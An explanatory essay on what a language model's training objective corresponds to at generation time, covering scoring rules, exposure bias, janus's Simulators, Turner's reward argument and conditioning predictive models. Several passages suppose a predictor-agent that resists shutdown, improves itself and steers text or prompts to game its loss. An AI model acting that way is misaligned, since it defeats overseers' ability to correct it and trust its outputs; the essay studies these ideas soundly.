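# What a model's prediction objective means at deployment, when there is no target to predict

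## Predicting with a target and generating without one

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to whatever came next. People then use the finished model for a different task, writing new text.

The phrase "next-token prediction" describes both what a model does in training and what it does when it writes, and the same machinery does both. In training, every prediction has a target, the known correct answer against which the developers score it, but when the model writes there is no such answer, because whatever it produces becomes the next token. This raises the question of what, if anything, the training objective corresponds to once the model is writing, and researchers base further arguments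 on their answers. If a writing model is still "predicting", one can ask what it is predicting, how well it does so, and whether it could get a better score by changing the world instead of describing it.

The question is simplest for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Companies then put most base models through post-training, often reinforcement learning, to turn them into assistants or agents.

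### Training on text that already exists

Models work on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on how language models work, explains the training set-up with a sequence of five tokens, $t_0$ to $t_4$. The model's input is $t_0, t_1, t_2, t_3$, and the targets are $t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4$, the same sequence shifted by one place. Five tokens therefore yield four predictions, and nobody has to label the data because each target is the next token in the text.

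When the model predicts $t_3$, it can use only $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$, because a mask inside the network hides everything later. At the next position, where the target is $t_4$, the input includes the true $t_3$, even if the model gave that token a probability of only 1%. Researchers call this practice teacher forcing, a term that goes back to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Because the whole text is available in advance, the computer can score all the positions in a single pass.

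The score is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target. A probability of 0.5 on the correct token gives a loss of about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.605. Training averages this loss over the positions and changes the model's weights to lower the average.

Log loss belongs to a family that statisticians studied long before language models, mostly because they wanted to grade weather forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a way of scoring that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Suppose the forecaster states a distribution $P$, the outcome really comes from a distribution $Q$, and $S(P,Q)$ is the average penalty. The scoring rule is proper if

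$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

so that no other statement beats the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) identifies the usual language-model loss as exactly this score.

The definition requires $Q$ to stay fixed, so the outcome comes from $Q$ whatever the forecaster says. This holds trivially for a model training on old text, since the text was finished before the prediction began.

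The guarantee is also limited to contexts that occur in the data. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of the theorem for conditional predictions, the kind a language model makes. It shows that minimising a strictly proper score recovers the correct distribution of the next item given the context, for all contexts except a set with probability zero. The loss therefore doesn't constrain what the model predicts in a context that never occurs.

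### The sampling loop

A model generates text in a loop. Sebastian Raschka illustrates one pass with the prompt "Every effort moves you". The model computes scores at every position, but the loop uses only those at the last position, which are for the token after "you". A softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and a rule then picks a token, such as a comma. The program appends the comma to the prompt and gives the result to the model as its next input. The loop ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, the output reaches a maximum length, or a rule in the application stops it. Text produced by repeatedly sampling from the model and feeding each output back in is called a rollout.

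The rule for picking each token is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after the user has altered them with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 changes a 70/30 split between two tokens to roughly 84/16. The training loss doesn't determine which temperature to use.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain that people often conflate teacher-forced training with this generation loop, and they define the two separately. Their paper also contains the best argument that the difference is harmless. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a model got all of those conditional probabilities exactly right, sampling from them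 unmodified would produce texts with the same frequencies as the data. Training therefore pushes the distribution of rollouts towards the distribution of existing texts, but it does not evaluate any particular rollout.

A real model's conditional probabilities are only approximately right, which can cause problems in the generation loop. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if each token has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is above 0.86. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the underlying mismatch, usually called exposure bias. The model always has the correct previous tokens in training but has its own at inference, where one mistake can lead to many more. The limit on the conditional theorem helps explain why, since a mistake may put the model in a context that was rare or absent in training, where the loss did little to shape its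 predictions.

On some tasks, models trained with teacher forcing learn the wrong thing from the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan built one such task from graphs with a central node and several arms. The prompt lists the edges and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and the correct response is the path between them. The first step requires working out which arm leads to the goal, but once the true first step is in the input, every later step only requires looking up the next edge. Under teacher forcing, the models learned the lookup but not the first step. Both a transformer and Mamba, a model of a different design, failed completely on new graphs of the same kind, though the task is easy to solve by tracing the path backwards from the goal.

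In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed "scheduled sampling", which mixes the model's own tokens into its training inputs to close the gap between training and generation. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) judges the method inapplicable to language because the mixed text is so often ungrammatical, false or incoherent. Part of the problem is that the targets still come from the original text and may not fit the altered input. For example, if the model's own token "Spain" replaces "France" in "The capital of France is Paris", the target is still "Paris", which is now wrong.

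All of these complaints are about accuracy, though, which requires a correct answer to compare against. The 0.86 calculation assumes a prompt with one correct response, but most writing has no single correct version.

### One prompt, scored twice

Take a prompt that the training texts continue with token A 70% of the time and with token B 30% of the time. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Its expected log loss against the data is

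$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The derivative of the loss is zero at $q = 0.7$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 nats. The loss never reaches zero because the data vary, and a model that is more certain than the data support has a higher loss.

Now keep the formula and change the target. Let the model draw a token from its own distribution, and score it on that token. A comes up with probability $q$, so the expected loss is

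$$-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

which is the entropy of the model's own distribution, a measure of how spread out it is.

| Probability on A | Expected loss against the data | Expected loss against the model's own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always B) | infinite | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.056 |
| 100% (always A) | infinite | 0 |

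When there is an outside target, the formula rewards calibration, meaning probabilities that match the real frequencies. Otherwise it rewards certainty, whichever continuation the model is certain of. A model that always writes B therefore gets a perfect score, even though B is the less common continuation.

A decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel give for scoring rules in general explains why. The expected penalty is the entropy of the true distribution plus a divergence that measures how far the forecast is from the truth. At 90% on A, the loss of 0.765 is 0.611 of entropy plus 0.154 of divergence. When the model is also the source of the outcome, forecast and truth are the same distribution, so the divergence is zero for every model. The expected penalty is then just the entropy, which can only be lowered by spreading the probabilities less.

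Replacing log loss with another strictly proper rule doesn't help. The entropy of any such rule is a strictly concave function of the distribution, so over a finite set of tokens it is lowest at a corner, where one token has all the probability. In the example, Brier's squared-error rule gives $q(1-q)$, which is also zero when $q$ is 0 or 1.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialise, and sharpness, the concentration of a forecast, as a property of the forecast alone. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Without independent events, calibration is undefined, and only sharpness can still be assessed.

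In ordinary generation, the program computes no loss and leaves the weights unchanged, so nothing drives a deployed model from 70/30 towards always-A. Even a procedure that did score the outputs would favour certainty only if it counted the effect of the model's probabilities on which token appears. Suppose someone collects a large batch of the 70/30 model's outputs and afterwards treats them as ordinary data. About 70% of the batch is A, so the best fit is again 70/30, and on average there is no push in either direction. What "minimising log loss" would amount to therefore depends on whether the system can lower its loss through its own outputs.

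### Three ways for a target to be missing

When a model generates text, the target does not exist until the model writes it. A request for a short story, for example, comes with no existing text to predict. In other cases, only part of the output has a target. A mathematics problem can have a known answer but no set wording for the steps that lead to it. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) studies models that write out a chain of reasoning before an answer. Its evaluation checks only the last token and treats the earlier ones as auxiliary computation.

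In forecasting, the target arrives later. If somebody asks a model for the probability that a bill will pass by March, the answer can be scored in March. Models are now good enough for this to be a serious use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, general-purpose models were by May of that year approaching the accuracy of the pooled community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, though they were still well behind its professional forecasters. If the forecast has no influence on the event, everything about proper scoring rules still applies. But people may read the forecast and react in ways that affect the event, so that $Q$ changes with the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, even under a proper rule, the forecast with the best expected score then generally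 doesn't match the odds it brings about. Generation looks like the extreme case of a forecast that affects its own outcome, because the next token is drawn from the forecast and so any forecast matches the odds it brings about.

In the hypothetical case, there is never a target. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, imagine giving a model an observation of a researcher starting a project and asking for an observation of the outcome a year later. If no such researcher ever starts, there will never be a true text to compare with the model's. The output still doesn't seem arbitrary, because some continuations fit what researchers can do in a year and others don't. So there may be a fact about what would have happened, or at least better and worse guesses at it. We can't say the same about the next line of a story that nobody has written.

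These cases can overlap in a single request. If a user prompts a model for next year's newspaper front page, the output is a piece of writing. It is also a forecast if one reads it as a claim about the real newspaper, and a hypothetical if the prompt stipulates an event that won't occur. The loss has no term for what the user meant.

### Four answers

The dispute is about what the objective corresponds to, not whether models are "merely" predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor mixes up levels of description, because at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next piece of sense data. Accepting this argument still leaves open what the objective corresponds to when there is no target to predict.

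On a deflationary view, the objective stops applying when training stops, leaving a fixed function from text to probabilities that people may use as they like.

Hubinger and colleagues interpret the objective at deployment as predicting hypothetical text. In their account, a prompt conditions the model, which means the model treats the words as observed and updates on everything connected with them. The output is then a sample of what would follow in a world where those words had been included in the training set.

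*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that when a model generates without a target, its task changes from prediction to choosing actions. On this view, the model must treat its own tokens as interventions. Because it chose them itself, they are not evidence about the facts that would normally have produced them.

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue that once a model's outputs feed back into its inputs, training may come to favour computations that make its predictions true. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) takes up this idea by treating tokens as actions that close a control loop between the model and its environment.

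Much of the disagreement is about whether the target is independent of the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) notes that in ordinary training the data already exist and do not depend on what the model does, so there is no reason for a prediction to take account of its own effects. It concedes that this assumption fails for data that depend on the model's behaviour, and that it is unclear what a model predicting itself should output. For that case, the table has two entries of zero, always A and always B, and the formula ranks them equally.

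## The view that the objective ends when training ends

On the deflationary view, training to minimize log loss explains why a model's weights have the values they do, but no part of the finished model has to work to minimize that loss.

The arithmetic of a single training step makes this plausible. The score that a token gets before the softmax is its logit. If the model's probability for token $i$ is $p_i$, the derivative of the log loss with respect to that token's logit $z_i$ is

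$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Training changes the weights so as to move the logits the opposite way. In the earlier 70/30 example, suppose a model puts 90% on token A. When the target is A, training pushes A's logit up with a strength of 0.1, and when the target is B, it pushes A's logit down with a strength of 0.9. The average push is $0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.9 = -0.2$, so A loses probability. At 70% the pushes cancel.

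Each training update requires a target $y$ to subtract from the model's prediction, and there is no target when the model generates text. The 70/30 split in its predictions remains only because training produced it.

### No rollouts in training

janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI company Conjecture, made the best-known case for this view in the essay *Simulators* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. The essay is about base models such as GPT-3, and it argues against the idea that such a model is an agent whose goal is to predict text well.

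janus asks what an agent like that would do. It would want text to be easier to predict, so given the chance it would write predictable text or arrange to receive easy prompts. It would want to become a better predictor, so it would try to improve itself. It couldn't predict anything after a shutdown, so it would resist one. Researchers expect much the same behaviour from agents with almost any goal, and they call this instrumental convergence.

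According to janus, there is no reason to expect base models to make later text easier to predict, because they produce no rollouts in training, so the consequences of their outputs are never evaluated. A model that could do this would get the same loss as one that couldn't, since the later text in training is already fixed.

One can see the difference in the formulas. For a model with weights $\theta$ and a collection of texts $D$, the training loss is

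$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ln p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the texts, so the only way to lower the loss is to give the texts in $D$ more probability. If the texts came from the model instead, changing $\theta$ would also change which texts the formula scores, and the gradient would become

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\ln p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)\right].$$

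Descending that gradient makes the model write more of the text to which it already assigns high probability. The agent story predicts this push towards easy text, but ordinary training doesn't include it.

Other kinds of training do give a network some control over what it is judged on. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. janus describes a GAN for anime pictures that always draws characters in poses that hide their hands, because hands are hard to draw and the network does better by avoiding them. A GAN for text might likewise steer a conversation away from topics that would expose it as a machine, and janus would be willing to call that an agent that wants to roleplay accurately. So the argument is about a particular way of training and doesn't cover every network that produces text.

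janus calls the pressure from log loss "deontological", after the kind of ethics that judges an act in itself instead of by its results. The loss judges the probability that the model gave to this token, here, and ignores anything that the output might cause. The usual word for a system with this property is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output for its own score, without regard to its effect on later scores. janus adds a qualification. A transformer can look back at its computations at earlier positions, so training also shapes those computations to be useful for later predictions. This means that the network's internal work isn't myopic, but it still gives the network no reason to change the text, because in training it can't.

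### The simulator and its characters

Base models write text in which characters have goals. Given a prompt about a smuggler, a base model writes a continuation in which the smuggler makes plans, bribes officials and looks for a way across the border. janus distinguishes the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, which are the people and things in the text it generates. The model resembles a law of physics, and the characters resemble objects that obey it. Physics governs animals that have goals and rocks that don't, without having the animals' goals itself. On this analogy, a character's goals or gaps in knowledge need not be the model's.

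The comparison explains some features of base models that are odd if one thinks of the model as the agent. One story can contain several characters with opposed aims, and the same network writes all of them. A character may vanish when the scene changes. The network will also write the mistake that ruins a villain's plan, because such stories tend to go that way. The philosopher David Chalmers had similarly compared GPT-3, soon after it came out, to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

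janus generalises this into the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursued with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. It follows from two premises. One is the older orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The other is that agents are among the things one can predict. A better predictor is therefore not restricted to predicting better agents, just as a good psychologist can predict foolish people.

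The training data support the same conclusion. The people in the texts have different goals and pursue them badly and inconsistently. Many tokens, such as the year in a date, have nothing to do with anyone's goals. And when the context leaves the next token uncertain, log loss favours spreading probability across the possible tokens, whereas an agent maximising some quantity has no general reason to act more randomly when it is unsure. No single goal summarises all this, so a model can fit the data well without having one.

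The thesis does not imply that a model is safe. If a model writes out the plans of a competent, malicious character and a program carries them out, the damage is the same whether or not the network cares about the result. janus also allows an exception in a footnote. Training gives the network no incentive to control its own prompts, but a simulated character who understood the situation might want to. By the same reasoning, a prompt could produce a character who wants to minimise log loss, but that goal would belong to the character, and a different prompt would remove it.

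### What carries over from reward to log loss

Alex Turner made a parallel argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). There, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to high reward more likely. Textbooks often describe the result as an agent that maximises reward, which Turner thinks confuses what the training did with the trained system's goal. By his definition, an agent is a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

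Turner imagines a person training an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the AI learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to do so again. But its decisions come from computations about rubbish, which give it no reason to want to press the button. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since nobody would assume that an agent wants its cognition updated.

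Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it won't necessarily produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. In a simpler example, an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward.

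Turner remarks that a similar lesson applies to loss signals, and most of it does. Like the reward, the loss is a number the training program uses to compute an update, and it isn't part of the model's input. Low loss also goes together with many other things, such as knowing grammar and being able to add, so a model that just computes good probabilities does as well in training as one that computes them for the sake of a low loss.

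One part of the argument is stronger for predictors than for the reinforcement learning agents it was originally about. Such an agent might press the button by accident early in training, and the algorithm would then make it more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model what pressing it would do. A model training on existing text takes no actions, so it can't press a button by accident.

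However, we can infer more about a finished model from log loss than from a reward function. A reward depends only on the action the agent took, while log loss over many texts determines a probability for every token in every common context. Anyone who knows the data can therefore forecast a base model's outputs fairly well by assuming that it predicts, even if nothing inside it aims to. "Predictor" is a good description of what the model does in familiar contexts, which is consistent with the deflationary view.

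Turner limits his claim to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, without planning. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent, would maximise reward because it is defined to, and he suspects that the important factor is how much of a system's computation at run time is search. The equivalent for text would be a program that tried several continuations and kept the one with the lowest expected loss. Unlike the ordinary sampling loop, that program would use the objective after training.

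Not everyone accepts the argument even for rewards. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms this is true of. The dispute doesn't apply to base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, but it does matter for models after post-training. Turner has partly conceded the point for those models. In a 2025 note, he says he hadn't understood in 2022 that a model trained on text could have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning starts. He writes that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts".

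### The job and the worker

The 2026 essay by Astral Codex Ten restates the distinction between what shaped a system and what the system does. It compares predicting tokens with predicting sense data, then adds an outer process, evolution, which built the brain that does the predicting. A person doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about reproduction or predicting sensations. A monk can even take a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

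The essay also gives an example from inside a model, taken from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token prediction task. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the current position in the line as points along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training on log loss produced this mechanism, but the mechanism itself counts characters. This fits the deflationary view well, although the research concerns one small skill and couldn't rule out a goal elsewhere in the network.

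The comparison with evolution supports the view less than it first appears to. People don't pursue genetic fitness, but they do have goals, many of which, like food and sex, used to correlate with fitness. So a process can produce something that has objectives without passing on its own. But the comparison leaves out that evolution acted on the consequences of behaviour. An animal that changed its surroundings to its advantage left more offspring, whereas a base model in training has no surroundings to change.

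### Is predicting harder than writing?

A different complaint is that talk of imitation or simulation makes the training task sound too easy. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk theorist Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting people's text is harder than being one of those people. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, a person can make a slip without effort, but a predictor has to model the person well enough to guess which slip is coming. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

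*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) makes the same point with a medical case history. The doctor only had to record that a patient with a cough later developed a fever, but a model predicting the word "fever" does better with a theory of the disease. There is no clear limit to how good that theory could get.

Yudkowsky's argument corrects the assumption that a model trained on human text can't surpass humans, but it doesn't conflict with *Simulators*, where janus had already written that the most capable example in the data doesn't limit what a model can learn. One reviewer accused Yudkowsky of sliding from the safe claim that the training task is prediction to the contestable claim that the trained model is a predictor. Another reader took the post to mean only that the task is harder than reaching human-level performance at it, which is true of most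 tasks, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. On that reading, the argument is about the objective and leaves open what the objective becomes after training.

We can sometimes learn very little about a system from the difficulty of its training objective. A commenter illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A trained player that wins a third of its games, as it would by playing at random, has not learned to break the encryption.

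One version of the objection does cause trouble for the word "simulator". A cryptographic hash is a string of characters that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. If each hash in the training data comes before its text, and the text is too varied to guess, a realistic model can do no better at each character of the hash than give each of the 16 possible digits an equal chance, for a loss of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ nats. Another model might internally select a plausible text, compute its hash, and put 99% on the correct digit for that text. The hash in the data nearly always belongs to some other text, so this model's average loss is about 6.86 nats per character.

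When the two models generate text, the first produces random digits followed by a text that doesn't match them, while the second produces a matching pair like those in the data. Training favours the first model, although its rollouts are visibly wrong. The chain rule guarantees that a perfect model would get both the predictions and the rollouts right, but it would have to break the hash. janus describes training as optimising a "simulation objective", which overstates what training does for models with limited computing power. Training optimises the individual steps, and any convincing text they add up to is a by-product.

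### Sampled text or inner mechanism

A critical review of *Simulators* on the forum LessWrong called its core thesis wrong. The reviewer defined a simulator as something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly, and doubted that GPT-4 handles arithmetic or factual questions this way. An actor playing a historical figure reads about the period and plans the difficult scenes, and much of that thinking doesn't simulate anyone. The reviewer had also seen readers draw bad conclusions from the essay, for example that models couldn't exceed human performance, or that larger models would only simulate more faithfully and so carried no risk.

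janus replied that the essay mostly says "obvious and uncontroversial things" and that people who find controversial claims in it have mostly misread it. Other readers spelled out the intended meaning. The thing that evolves is the text, one step of time is the addition of one token, and the model is the rule that takes the text from one step to the next. How the network computes that rule is a separate matter. The essay supports this reading, since it locates the simulation in the loop that repeatedly calls the model. But it also uses the word "physics" dozens of times, and it is easy to see how people came away with a picture of a small world running inside the network.

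The reviewer then asked what such a modest claim predicts, since almost any system that runs in steps would count. One answer was that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can't take the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style, because it was trained to win, whereas a base model was trained to match its data. Another commenter's rule of thumb for forecasting a base model was to work out what real process most likely produced the text so far, and then what that process would write next. The rule isn't literally true, because a model won't factor a large number just because the supposed author could. But it works well as a first guess, and it doesn't refer to the model wanting anything.

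The reviewer's objection doesn't refute the modest reading. But on that reading, *Simulators* makes no claim about what happens inside the network, so it can't establish that the network has no goals.

### What a missing incentive leaves open

janus's argument shows that training on existing text doesn't favour a model that steers. It doesn't show that training opposes one. Take two models that give identical probabilities on every training text and differ only on text they have written themselves. Their losses are equal, and so nothing in the loss selects between them. Which one comes out of training depends on other things, like the design of the network and the kinds of functions that training finds easily.

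janus is open about this. The claim that GPT is a simulator comes with the condition that it is "inner-aligned", meaning that whatever the model has learned to do agrees with the objective that trained it. If that failed and a model came to have preferences about the consequences of its outputs, janus sees no reason to assume that they would be about predicting text. The essay also lists, as an open question, whether powerful models will predict self-fulfilling prophecies.

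The remaining argument is about the burden of proof. A hidden agent that cares about prediction is an extra hypothesis, and janus had seen no evidence for it. Steering would also use capacity that the network could use for predicting, with no gain in training. Assuming there is no such agent seems a reasonable default for base models, though the case for it is weaker than some of the essay's admirers make it sound. Experiments can test whether a given model steers.

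The view has more difficulty explaining what makes an answer good. janus holds that as a model improves, its rollouts should become harder to tell from the training texts. That standard fails when a prompt is unlike anything in those texts, since many rules could fit the data equally well and disagree elsewhere, as janus acknowledges. A strict deflationist can reply that no continuation is then right or wrong, but this is hard to accept when somebody describes a drug trial that nobody has run and asks for the results.

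## The view that generation answers a question about hypothetical text

Hubinger and colleagues think it is meaningful to ask a base model for the results of a drug trial that nobody has run, even though there are no results to predict. On their account, a model given the opening of a trial report estimates what would have come next if that opening had appeared in its training data. This is the same objective as in training, applied to hypothetical text.

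This claim is stronger than the deflationary one because it implies that the trained network contains some model of the world and uses it to work out what text the world would produce. Hubinger and colleagues adopt the claim as an assumption, and they list alternatives, such as a loose collection of heuristics or an agent with some other aim. They want an assumption of this kind because predicting what a model will do with an unfamiliar prompt requires an account of how it generalises, which good predictions in training don't provide.

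### The camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues, describes an AI that predicts what a security camera will show. Hubinger and colleagues apply this idea to language models, where the "camera" is the process that turns events into training text: people write things down, some of the writing reaches the internet, a developer's software collects part of it, and filters and a tokeniser process what was collected. No prompt can access anything that could never leave a trace in that process.

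A good predictor of such a camera has to reason backwards from the text to its source. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a continuation, and $h$ the hidden circumstances: who wrote the text, when, why, and what had happened. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x), \qquad P(h \mid x) \propto P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The second expression is what Hubinger and colleagues call back inference. In their example, if we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it is already in the ground today. What a model infers also depends on the information it already has. Given the news that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

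The formula describes an ideal reasoner. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues posted a version of their work on a forum, where a reader asked how literally to take the formula. The reply was that back inference is a "conceptual handle" and that they don't expect the network to implement it. They do think large models must represent more than one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

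The camera also limits what a prompt can stipulate. In the original report, the camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a thief can take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens that shows it still in place. The image is the same either way, so conditioning on the image isn't the same as conditioning on the diamond being there. A prompt supplies what Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional, which fixes what the camera recorded but not the facts behind the recording.

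The gap can be large. Suppose that 10% of candidate drugs work, and that a report of success appears for 90% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 drugs, 90 that work and 180 that don't get such a report. A prompt that opens with a report of success therefore calls for text about a drug that has only a one in three chance of working. Adding a regulator's approval or a second successful trial to the prompt would raise the odds, but these additions are also text and could be false.

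### A news page from 2035

Suppose a model whose training data end in 2026 is given the top of a newspaper's front page, dated March 2035, with the headline "Last coal power station closes". To continue the page well, the model has to weigh the page's possible sources. The weights below are made up, and $c$ is the chance that the process that collected the page was still running in 2035.

| Source of the page | Weight | What would follow |
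|---|---|---|
| A real newspaper in 2035 | $950c$ | the news of that day |
| A story set in 2035 | 30 | whatever the plot needs |
| A parody or a forgery | 10 | jokes, or claims meant to deceive |
| An AI asked to imagine 2035 | 8 | an AI's idea of the future |
| Somebody's prompt to a model | 2 | the rest of the prompt |

The probability that the page is real is $950c/(950c+50)$. If $c$ is 10%, this is about 66%, and the output will mostly be an attempt at a forecast. If $c$ is 1%, it falls to 16%, and the output will mostly be invented. If $c$ is zero, the page cannot be real.

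Every page in the training data is consistent both with a camera that stopped for good in 2026 and with one that paused and will resume, so the data don't settle $c$. Taken literally, the view supports setting $c$ to zero. The training data contain nothing written after 2026, so if this page had turned up there, somebody must have made it up in 2026 or earlier. A forecast requires a different hypothetical, in which the same kind of collection continues until 2035. Hubinger and colleagues note that this isn't far-fetched, because developers sometimes train a finished model further on newer text.

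The less obvious rows of the table also matter in practice. In one of their experiments, a GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by stating that an "AI writer" had written it. They take this as a sign that, by the end, the model assigned a high probability to the text having come from an AI, though they add that post-training may have biased it. If a model treats the page as somebody's prompt, it may continue with more instructions instead of news, making the output useless for most purposes.

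Hubinger and colleagues also tested how GPT-3.5 handled future dates. Even when they prompted it to write an authentic future text, it tended to use "today" for the present. When they asked whether newspaper excerpts were genuine, the model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report on midterm elections from a year that had none. They tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5, which is now very old, treated text about the future as fiction.

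More recently, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used verb tense to measure which year a model writes as if it were in. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be a past form ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The model's implied present is the year at which present and future forms become more likely than past ones. Across 13 base models, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data, so by default base models write as if from about the time their data end.

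They then tested a small model with some post-training, setting the current year in its instructions to each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked directly, but its verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7% of cases. Other models did better, though the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got the tense right for only 53.3% of the years. A predictor that inferred a single hidden date and used it throughout would have changed both its answer and its tenses. The test used a bare statement of the year instead of a realistic page, and models with post-training, so a base model might still treat a dated front page differently. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a date in the prompt affects everything that should depend on it.

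Past dates should be easier, because real pages from the past exist. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe Talkie, a "vintage" model they trained only on text from before 1931. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models write in the style of a given period, the base version of Talkie matched the requested date 54.4% of the time. The modern model Qwen2.5 7B matched it 4.8% of the time, and its text was about 105 years off.

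A defender of the camera account can reply that a modern imitation is the correct continuation of a request in modern English for a letter from 1850, because that is what usually follows such a request in a modern collection of text. This may well be right, but it also shows how hard the account is to refute from outputs alone, since nearly any output is the right continuation under some hypothesis about the source.

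Hubinger and colleagues suggest two changes to training that would narrow the hypotheses. Developers could attach the true date and web address to every document, so that a model learns the difference between a page from 2035 and a page that only claims to be from that year. They could also train on text in chronological order, so that each new document is later than those the model has already seen. Either change would make a request for a 2035 page more like the training task. Hubinger and colleagues hope to use such prompts to obtain research that nobody has done yet, though that plan has other difficulties.

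### Whether the hypothetical has an answer

On this view, a model given a prompt predicts how the text would have continued if it had been in the training data. For ordinary prompts, developers routinely check such predictions. They set some text aside before training and afterwards measure the model's log loss on it. Because that text could easily have been in the training data, its actual next token is exactly what the model is supposed to predict.

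This view has a problem with prompts that the process behind the data would never produce. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a simple artificial language in which every text has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a ever follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so its probability in the true distribution is zero. The probability of any continuation given that prompt is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A trained model will still continue the prompt. It might add "bb", which satisfies the first rule by making the numbers equal, or it might do something else.

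Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it forbidden prompts of eight letters. The transformer evened up the numbers in 43.7% of cases, whereas an untrained network never did. They then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, which rewarded evening up in one model and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on test data from the language but continued the forbidden prompts very differently. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7%. They attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to find some functions more easily than others. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) follows this up by studying the role of the network's architecture in several such languages.

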